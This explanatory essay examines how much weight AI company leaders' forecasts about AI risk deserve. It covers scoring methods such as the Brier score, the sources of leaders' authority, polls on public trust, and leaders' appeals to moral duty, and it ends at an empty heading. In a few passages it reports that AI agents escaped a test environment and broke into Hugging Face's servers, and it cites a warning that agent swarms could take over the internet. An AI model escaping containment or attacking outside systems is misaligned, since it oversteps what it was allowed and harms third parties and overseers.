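# How much weight predictions about AI risk from industry leaders deserve

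## What have AI company leaders predicted, and how can a prediction be scored?

Many of the best-known predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) come from the founders and chief executives of the companies that build the most capable systems. They tell governments, investors and reporters how soon AI will overtake people, what damage it will do on the way, and whether anyone will be able to control it. Their predictions conflict. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading provider of AI processors, had put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at zero (King, 2026, *There's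 '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*). This section describes who these speakers are, what they have predicted, and how to judge afterwards whether a prediction was good.

### Who counts as an industry leader

An industry leader is a founder, chief executive or chief scientist who speaks publicly for a company that builds or sells advanced AI. Altman, Amodei and Huang qualify, as does Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* covered his remarks alongside those of several colleagues.

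Demis Hassabis and Jensen Huang both remain industry leaders despite job changes in 2026. Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave up its daily management in August to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is a borderline case, but it makes sense to count him because he runs the laboratory that builds Meta's models and speaks for it in public.

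Employees are a separate group from chief executives, though news coverage often fails to distinguish their statements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within ten years. The Standard's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* makes clear that these researchers, not the chief executives, supplied the date and the number that month. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, but that does not commit him to Coxon's deadline.

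Independent scientists don't speak for any company, so their forecasts are not part of the industry leaders' record, even though their warnings often appear in the same articles as Altman's or Amodei's. The two best known are Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

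### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by both scientists and industry leaders. The signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and executives from Microsoft and Google. Nobody signed for Meta, as the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that day. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

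Elon Musk had already signed a different document in March 2023, a letter in which he and more than 1,000 others asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) treated the letter and the May statement as successive steps in one campaign, but only the March letter made a specific demand.

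The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it was kept short to open up discussion and to let people who took the most severe risks seriously see how many others did too. But its single sentence leaves out most of what a forecast needs, including a probability, a date and an account of how extinction would come about. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%, so it can't be used to compare the signatories' accuracy. It is good evidence that they were willing to say in public that the risk deserved attention. Critics objected to the subject itself. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the talk of monsters a distraction from present practices such as data theft and heavy energy use.

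### Where the leaders stood in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed its general direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it. He replied that laboratories already have strong reasons to be careful, because customers will refuse agents that disobey them and because harm brings legal liability. Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety* reproduced much of his post. On 22 November Musk claimed that superintelligence had already arrived, as reported in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*.

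| Leader and post in late November 2026 | Public position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Signed the May 2023 statement; agreed in September 2026 that "we need to pace the frontier" | The New Indian Express |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Signed the May 2023 statement; wrote in September 2026 that "building it too fast is reckless" | Hindustan Times |
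| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | Signed the May 2023 statement; said in September 2026 that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" | The New Indian Express |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and owner of xAI | Signed the March 2023 pause letter; wrote "Dario is right" in September 2026 and "super intelligence has arrived" in November | The New Indian Express; Mint |
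| Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive of Meta | Wrote in August 2026 that he found it surprising that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom"; rejected calls for a slowdown in September | Asianet Newsable |
| Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia | Said in September 2026 that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the industry should not slow down | King |

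The leaders divide less neatly into camps than the table suggests. Only weeks earlier, Huang had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) noted the change of tone in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Meta's two most prominent voices also differ. In November, Wang wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without limit, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has taken a middle position. He favours a deliberate pace and thinks AI outside human control is not worth pursuing, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*.

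Leaders who play down the danger also disagree about the technology. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, promises that people will be using superintelligence, AI beyond human capacity, "in the next few years". Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce has called the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) a kind of "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A single scale from optimist to pessimist would hide this difference.

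### Three kinds of forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Amodei made one at Davos in 2025, when he predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo reported.

A harm forecast is a prediction of damage short of global catastrophe, such as job losses, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. One example is Altman's warning of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source AI models. It appears in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*.

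A catastrophe forecast is a prediction about whether AI will kill a large share of humanity or permanently remove human control. Huang's "0 per cent" is one, even though he offered it as reassurance, and it is unusually precise. Leaders who give a probability of disaster, or p(doom), often don't give a date.

These have to be judged separately because success at one says little about the others. Suppose that a certain catastrophe can happen only if AI first reaches some level of capability. Then

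P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe, given the capability).

Two hypothetical leaders both think the capability is 80% likely to arrive by 2030. One thinks that if it does, catastrophe by that date is 5% likely, and the other thinks 50%, so their overall forecasts are 4% and 40%. If the capability arrives on time, both deserve the same credit for predicting it. Their overall forecasts rise to 5% and 50%, still a factor of ten apart, and the capability's arrival doesn't show which of them is right about the risk.

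Harm can also come before a predicted capability, so a leader could be years off about AGI and still be right about cyberattacks. In July 2026, while people were still arguing about whether AGI existed, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

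A prediction can be scored only if it can be resolved, which means judging by criteria fixed beforehand whether the predicted event happened. Predictions about AGI are hard to resolve. Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's term as president, which gives a deadline of January 2029. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, but that definition leaves room for dispute about what would count. By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and Huang were speaking openly of AGI's arrival, as Axios reported, and in November Musk declared that superintelligence was already here. In the same month the AI scientist Yann LeCun pointed to weaknesses in self-driving and robotics and judged current systems well short of general intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control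 of Society's Future* (2026). They disagreed even though they were looking at much the same systems. A forecaster could have avoided this dispute by naming a test, a passing mark and a judge in 2025. All three are clear, for example, in the question of whether an AI system will reach the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain year.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "70%" about a hundred different events, roughly seventy of them should occur. Measuring calibration takes many numerical forecasts. Forecasts can be well calibrated and still useless. Someone who answers "50%" to every question, in a set where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

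The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises both faults. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. Then average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)².

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering "50%" every time earns 0.25.

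Suppose one leader gives a 90% chance that an event will happen by the end of the year and another gives 30%. If the event does not happen, the first leader scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.49. One result proves little, since a well-calibrated forecaster who says "90%" will be wrong one time in ten. Luck matters much less over dozens of questions.

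Because the error is squared, leaders who exaggerate should expect a worse score than if they had announced what they believe. Suppose a leader believes an event is 30% likely but announces 90% to get attention. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Announcing 30% would lower it to 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Announcing the true belief gives the best expected score for any belief *b*, because the expected score from announcing *q*, which is *b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*², is lowest when *q* equals *b*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

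Claims of certainty risk the largest scoring penalty. Musk has said that AI will "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, according to Gizmodo. Saying 100% instead of 95% improves his score by 0.0025 if he is right and worsens it by 0.0975, about forty times as much, if he is wrong. Huang takes the same risk by giving a probability of zero.

### Vague words and conditional warnings

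Few public statements by leaders fit the formula, usually because they use words like "could" or "may" instead of giving a probability. Someone who says that AI could cause a disaster might mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. If no disaster happens, the first reading scores 0.0025 and the second 0.36, so the score depends almost entirely on the number the scorer chooses. Such a statement also can't be proved wrong, because the speaker can claim to have foreseen the disaster if it happens and to have called it only possible if it doesn't.

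Phrases such as "within a few years" leave the date vague, just as "could" leaves the probability vague. Zuckerberg's promise about superintelligence might be due in 2028 or in 2031, and a sympathetic reader can always allow another year. Altman's "probably" is better because it implies more than 50%, and a scorer can try several values above that to see whether the verdict changes. Reassuring statements are no more exact than alarming ones. Huang's remark in October 2026 that AI is "completely in our control", for example, has no test or deadline.

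Reporting can make a forecast even less precise. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* in The New Indian Express, Amodei warned in his September essay that, unless companies spent longer on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm "might be able to take over the internet" within six to twelve months. Business Today reported the warning as being that agents could take over the internet within six months, which shortened the deadline and left out the condition about safeguards. Even the fuller version is ambiguous. "Might be able to" literally describes a capability, which could exist without any swarm ever using it, but most readers will take it as a prediction of harm.

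The missing "unless" matters most, because it changes what would count as a mistake. If an engineer says a bridge will fall unless the city repairs it, and the bridge stands after the city repairs it, the engineer was not wrong. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, reasoned this way in 2023 when he held up international cooperation on nuclear war as the model for AI. Those who had warned of nuclear war were not wrong merely because cooperation helped prevent it.

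A conditional warning can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose a leader says that a major attack is 60% likely without new safeguards and 5% likely with them. If companies install the safeguards and no attack follows, the 5% forecast gets a good score of 0.0025, but the 60% forecast can't be scored because it assumed there would be no new safeguards.

This protection is easy to abuse. If any precaution at all counts as "acting", the warning can never be proved wrong, because the speaker can attribute every year without the predicted harm to the precautions. Speakers can prevent this by saying beforehand which safeguards would be enough, and by when. The period covered by Amodei's warning ends in September 2027. If people still control the internet then, his warning will have been tested only if companies neglected the safeguards he had in mind, and outsiders will need to know what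 those were to judge.

When a prediction depends on a condition that is never met, near misses offer some evidence about what would have happened. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as such evidence, and it does show that agents can get out of a test environment and attack an outside company. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use because, according to The New Indian Express, some observers noted that people had disabled certain guardrails in the tests. Huang told Fortune that better containment and monitoring of the agents could have prevented such incidents, so his confidence also depends on a condition. He and Amodei could both be right about what happens with and without good safeguards, and still disagree about whether companies moving as fast as they can will put them in place.

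## Why are company leaders treated as authorities on AI risk?

Few people who heard Amodei and Huang contradict each other in September 2026 could check what either man knew about safeguards, so they had to go by outward signs. Both men know the technology, see new systems or chips long before the public does, have made fortunes, are often in the news and talk to governments. These are all reasons to listen to them, but not necessarily reasons to expect accurate forecasts.

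### Technical knowledge

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classified kinds of expertise in a 2002 paper and in their later book *Rethinking Expertise*. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can't do that work, but they can discuss it competently because they have spent enough time with people who do it. Amodei has contributory expertise in machine learning. He led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which measured how a language model's errors fall as its size, training data and computing power increase. Altman came to OpenAI from start-up investing, and his expertise is mostly interactional.

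Scaling laws are a forecasting method, so contributory expertise should help with forecasts of capability, but it helps less with forecasts of harm. The number of jobs lost after a new system goes on sale, for example, depends on employers, wages and the law, which are outside a machine-learning researcher's field. Collins and Evans use the term "referred expertise" for skill learned in one field and applied in another, as the manager of a large scientific project often does. Most chief executives who talk about unemployment or biological weapons have referred expertise at best, though Amodei trained as a biophysicist and has a better claim to expertise on biological weapons than his rivals. No one has contributory expertise in forecasting catastrophe, because no one has experience of people permanently losing control of AI.

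A company can also describe the subject in words that make its own engineers seem like the natural experts. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied the vocabulary of 454 documents that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles used forms of "safe" 687 times and "risk" 386 times, but "ethics" only seven times. Engineers can work on safety by testing and retraining models, whereas philosophers, unions or churches might claim an equal say on ethics. Wilfley and colleagues discuss the pattern alongside "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without making binding commitments. Word counts can't establish that motive, because researchers already used "AI safety" as the name of a technical field, and a company might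 avoid the word "ethics" because it dislikes empty declarations.

### Access to unreleased systems

Company leaders know about systems that their laboratories have built but keep secret until release. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of how Altman and Amodei write about the future, Barkett (2026) argues that this secrecy concentrates authority more than in earlier waves of digital technology, when journalists, critics and regulators had more room to contest founders' claims.

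Access to unreleased models helps company leaders predict the near future. A chief executive who watches a model pass a test in March can safely predict that the model on sale in June will pass it. But nobody has yet built the systems of 2030, and Barkett notes that even developers are unsure what the systems they are building now will be able to do. If leaders forecast well because of this access, they should beat outsiders on questions settled within a few months and lose most of that lead on questions settled years later.

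Leaders' access to unreleased models also makes them harder to correct. An outsider who doubts a claim about such a model has to wait for its release or rely on the few testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to whom companies give early access.

### Wealth, success and fame

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an explanation for why people defer to the successful on subjects far from the source of their success. Humans learn much of what they know by copying. Learners who can't judge skill directly look for signs of it, including the respect that other people already show. They often can't tell which of a successful person's habits brought the success, so they copy widely and defer to that person on other subjects too. This takes little effort and often works, but it is also self-reinforcing, because learners treat each new admirer as a further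 sign of merit.

Personal wealth is a poor sign of foresight about AI. Forbes estimates Musk's fortune at about $890 billion, Huang's at $194 billion, Amodei's at $15.5 billion and Altman's at $3.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. The gaps mostly reflect how much of a company each man owns and what investors will pay for it.

Business success is better evidence. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind bet on large neural networks while many researchers doubted them, and the bet paid off. But it was one bet, and in 2010 the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed why correctly predicting one unlikely success can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that one in ten long shots succeeds. A bold forecaster gives each a 90% chance, and a cautious forecaster gives each 10%. After ten long shots, the bold forecaster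 has a Brier score of 0.73 and the cautious one has 0.09, where lower is better. Yet only the bold forecaster predicted the one success, so anyone who picks experts by their famous successes will pick the worse forecaster. Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern among economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey, where those who predicted extreme outcomes correctly tended to have poorer records overall.

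A founder's forecast is also partly a plan for what the company will build. Barkett draws on research into technological expectations, according to which confident promises attract money, talent and legitimacy, making them more likely to be fulfilled. A leader who predicts a capability and then spends billions on building it can turn out right without any special foresight. This doesn't apply to forecasts of catastrophe, because no company is trying to cause one.

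Fame adds a further distortion. The management scholars Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock described in 2004 how journalists turn chief executives into celebrities. Journalists prefer to explain a company's results through a person rather than through market conditions, colleagues' work and luck, so they credit the chief executive. The executive may then believe the coverage and become overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, reported in 2005 that the experts the media sought out most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

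Reporters relied heavily on companies for AI news even before ChatGPT. A Reuters Institute study of 760 articles from six British news outlets in 2018 found that nearly 60% centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The proportions may well have changed since, but a reporter covering a product launch still has an obvious reason to call the company that made the product.

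The sociologist Max Weber called authority charismatic when it rests on a belief that a person has extraordinary gifts, rather than on tradition or legal office. Altman and Amodei hold office in their own companies, but no law obliges anyone outside to accept what they say about the future of humanity, so their authority on that subject is partly charismatic. Weber held that such authority lasts only while followers recognise it, and that a leader who goes too long without proving the gift will lose it. A leader who predicts superintelligence can put off the proof by moving the date, and one who predicts human extinction can never receive it because no followers would be left to recognise the gift.

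Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares AI warnings with Jewish and Christian prophecy and finds the same sequence in both: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the technologist, the only person who can make the machine safe. This would help explain why a founder's standing can rise with the danger he describes. Thelot also concludes that policymakers should be less concerned by the warnings than they are, because the warnings express ancient anxieties, but this doesn't follow. The rescues in the essay include scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A warning about a real asteroid would follow the same sequence as a false one, and people would need astronomical evidence to tell them apart.

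### Invitations from governments

In September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. Few business executives ever address the Council, though Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had spoken at its first meeting on AI in July 2023, alongside Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The Council's invitation to Altman and Amodei is strong evidence of their power but almost no evidence that their predictions are accurate. Its rules of procedure let it invite people it considers competent to supply information, and both men plainly qualify because they know what their laboratories are building and have a large say in how fast the work goes. Diplomats would have good reason to question them even if they had no skill at forecasting, just as they might question the head of a shipping line about a blockaded strait.

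Henrich and Gil-White's account of prestige predicts that people who see ambassadors listening to Altman will take that attention as a sign that he is an expert worth listening to. Reporters then have a new reason to quote him, and the next government to hold a hearing has a new reason to call him. All of this can happen without anyone checking whether his earlier predictions came true.

Company leaders also gain official standing without the accountability that government officials have. Barkett points out that states promoting a vision of the future answer, at least formally, to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic answer to investors. Voters can remove a government whose minister misleads the Council, but they can't remove a company's chief executive.

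### How two essays claim authority

Barkett argues that leaders also build authority by the way they write, and bases this on one essay each by Altman and Amodei, published on their personal websites. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, appeared on 23 September 2024. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, followed in October. Barkett read both closely for how they treat risk, uncertainty and history, then looked for what they share despite their different styles.

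Barkett's reading draws on two ideas. A "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is a society's shared picture of a desirable future, reached through science and technology and sustained by its institutions. Jasanoff and Kim were thinking of governments, such as those of the United States and South Korea when they promoted nuclear power. A "vanguard vision" is a future put forward by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to decide which futures are possible and which are desirable. Barkett argues that essays by chief executives now do for AI what state programmes did for nuclear power, and identifies four rhetorical operations in both texts.

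| Operation | What the writer does | Example from Altman | Example from Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Disclaims the role of prophet and then takes it up | Concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", then turns to its "tremendous" upside | Is "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalization | Presents advanced AI as the place where history was already going | Puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Writes that AI will bring humanity sooner to the democracy and rule of law it was heading for |
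| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a risk or a limit and then absorbs it into the hopeful story | Raises job losses, but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then projects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 |
| Implicit indispensability | Makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business | Writes "we" without marking where humanity ends and OpenAI begins | Names Anthropic only twice, and leaves out competitors and revenue |

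OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and each has reason to sound unlike the other, yet their leaders wrote the same kind of essay. Barkett's main inference is that the position of such a company pushes its leader towards this way of writing, whatever the leader's character.

The two essays match less closely than that conclusion requires. Altman's example of self-exemption is a concession about risk, and it would fit just as well under qualified acknowledgment. Only Amodei clearly disowns the role of prophet. Barkett also chose two essays of the same genre from the same few weeks to make the comparison fair, but this makes it hard to tell which features come from the leaders' position and which are common to any hopeful essay about technology. An essay on the same theme by a university scientist who doesn't run a company would have helped to separate the two.

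Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two texts can't show whether readers were persuaded, so the paper treats the essays only as attempts to establish a shared vision. Barkett also doesn't claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI, and a writer who uses all four operations can still make accurate predictions.

### Hedging, or a message to investors?

Barkett argues that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it, which is a useful test of whether Amodei's opening disclaimers are ordinary caution. The disclaimer about prophets fails this test because the predictions after it are still sweeping.

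Amodei's five limits, which include the slowness of the physical world and the need for data, do pass the test, because they lower his forecast, as a real hedge should. Barkett treats Amodei's numbers as rhetoric and quotes him asking why AI should not speed up biology a hundredfold. An ellipsis in that quotation removes his answer, which is that experiments take time and often have to wait for one another. Amodei's main guess is therefore a tenfold gain, and he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. Barkett is right that no model produced the figures, which is a reason to doubt them, but the hedge is still real.

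The other rival reading is that the essays are signals to the market. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this as partly true but replies that the essays also create the role their writers speak from, that of humanity's authorised steward, so the interests aren't fully formed before the writing. This reply is hard to check. If the essays were mainly signals, their optimism should rise before a company raises money and change when the audience changes. If the position itself produced them, the same vision should persist throughout. Two essays from one autumn can't show which pattern holds.

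Later events provide a rough check on this claim. According to Barkett, futures in which AI develops at a different pace "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays. Two years later, in the same job, Amodei devoted *We Must Pace the Frontier* to a slower pace. A leader in that job is evidently free to write something quite different. A weaker version of the claim is still tenable, because a leader who warns of danger can also present the company as essential to averting it.

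### Prominent and distrusted

In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 33% of US adults had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). Tech company leaders include executives who have little to do with AI.

A more specific poll, by CNBC and Generation Lab in August 2026, asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express reports that a majority said no about all nine. Distrust ranged from 65% for Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, with Amodei at 76%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman.

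Some of this distrust may reflect unfamiliarity. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), an April survey of 2,000 adults, 31% did not know of Altman, 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably. The CNBC figures for Nadella, 35% trust and 65% distrust, add up to 100%, so they include no "don't know" responses. A respondent who had never heard of Amodei may have had little choice but to say they distrusted him.

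The polls agree on little except that opinion is negative. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings of −33 for Amodei and −51 for Altman among 1,566 registered voters in May. Young people in the CNBC poll instead rated Altman above Amodei. Altman's −51 is also far below the −10 that Verasight's figures imply for him less than two weeks earlier. Some caution about the Veleonis release is reasonable because the company sells advice on public opinion and the release's message is that AI companies have a problem with it.

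Ratings of the companies vary as much. Axios (2026) ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in its annual Harris poll, but voters in the Veleonis survey viewed the company negatively on balance. OpenAI's score in the Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap has since grown to 12 points. Both groups have seen the same predictions from Altman come true or fail, so the widening gap has more to do with politics than with his accuracy.

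Leaders can be prominent without being trusted because editors and officials, not the public, choose who gets a hearing, and they pick people whose decisions matter. When Altman says that OpenAI will slow down or speed up, it is news even to readers who think badly of him, because he can make it happen.

The polls are also mainly about conduct. Someone can expect Altman to put profit before safety and still believe what he says about the next model, because trusting a person's intentions is different from trusting their knowledge. Amodei, too, wrote about intentions in a post quoted by Common Dreams (2026). He called the industry's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, and wrote that people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". Russell Brandom, an editor at TechCrunch, blamed experience with social media, and neither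 man traced the distrust to failed forecasts about AI.

Distrust can even reverse the effect of a message. After reading Zuckerberg's hopeful August 2026 manifesto, Brandom wrote that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn’t worried makes me more worried". One editor's reaction doesn't show how the public reacts, but it suggests that reassurance from an unpopular executive may alarm people whom an independent scientist could have calmed.

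Finding out whether the same AI warning persuades more people when it comes from a chief executive than from a professor takes an experiment rather than a poll, with randomly chosen groups reading identical words under different names. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss ran an experiment of this kind in 1951. They gave students articles on several subjects, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, articles attributed to trusted sources had changed more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the claims better than who had made them. If AI warnings work the same way, a claim from a distrusted executive can gain acceptance as people forget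 where they heard it.

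## What does a claim of moral duty add to a prediction?

The public distrusts AI executives mostly because it distrusts their motives, and leaders often respond by appealing to duty. They say they have a duty to warn of the danger, to build AI because less careful people otherwise would, and to deliver benefits such as cures. If the appeal works, it can make a forecast more persuasive without making it more accurate.

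### Duties to warn, to build and to deliver

Amodei described *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI risk, as an attempt "to jolt people awake". He also wrote that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. These statements are consistent because a duty to warn doesn't require a high probability of disaster. A ship's officer who thinks there is a 5% chance of an iceberg ahead should still wake the captain. A leader can therefore be sincere in sounding the alarm even when readers greatly overestimate how likely he thinks disaster is.

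In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI claimed a duty to build AI. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It made one exception, promising that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic explains its own existence in much the same way. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it called its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front.

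Amodei repeated this argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that staying out "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained how he thinks one careful company can improve the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

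Amodei's case for a duty to deliver AI's benefits is partly personal. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Altman made a less personal version of the claim in *The Intelligence Age*, writing that AI's upside is so great that "we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to handle the risks.

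All of these duties depend on forecasts, so they aren't evidence for those forecasts. If AI will cure most diseases within a decade, its developers may well have a duty to hurry, but a developer's sense of duty doesn't make the cures more likely.

The duty to build needs the most support, because it depends on a forecast of what other people will do. Amodei's forecast has changed. Early in 2026 he thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he was asking for a slowdown, and in November he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, although he still called stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable". He had reasons to change his mind, including faster progress over the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. But the duty looks quite different if rivals can be persuaded to slow down, and nobody has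 a good record of predicting whether they can.

### How duty raises a speaker's standing

Altman wrote that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now", a sentence Barkett calls a "moral warrant". Barkett argues that the main effect of this apparent forecast is to present whoever builds that future as acting for humanity instead of for a company. Readers who accept this will tend to see the builder's commercial interests as incidental.

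Barkett also describes a "humanitarian pivot", in which a writer argues that not proceeding would prolong the suffering of the world's most vulnerable people. Someone who wants to expose others to a danger normally has to justify it, but after the pivot the critic has to explain why patients should wait longer for a cure. Barkett finds something similar in Amodei's suggestion that AI will bring humanity sooner to the democracy it was already heading for, which makes opposing AI seem like a moral mistake. Both leaders' essays present people in poor countries as the chief beneficiaries, but those people had no part in deciding which risks were worth taking for their sake.

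The evidence for the pivot is weaker than for the other devices Barkett describes. Barkett says the pivot is spread across the two essays and doesn't trace it through particular passages. Amodei's later writing gives a clearer example in the story of his father, but he follows that story almost at once with an account of the risks and a call to slow down. He would be unlikely to ask for a delay if he were using patients' suffering only to silence critics.

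Readers disagree about how much credit Amodei deserves for a sense of duty. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suspicion that Amodei is protecting his market position and sees "a genuine obligation to describe what he thinks is coming". Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Neither reading has much bearing on whether powerful AI is one or two years away, as the essay suggested it could be.

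### Sincerity and accuracy

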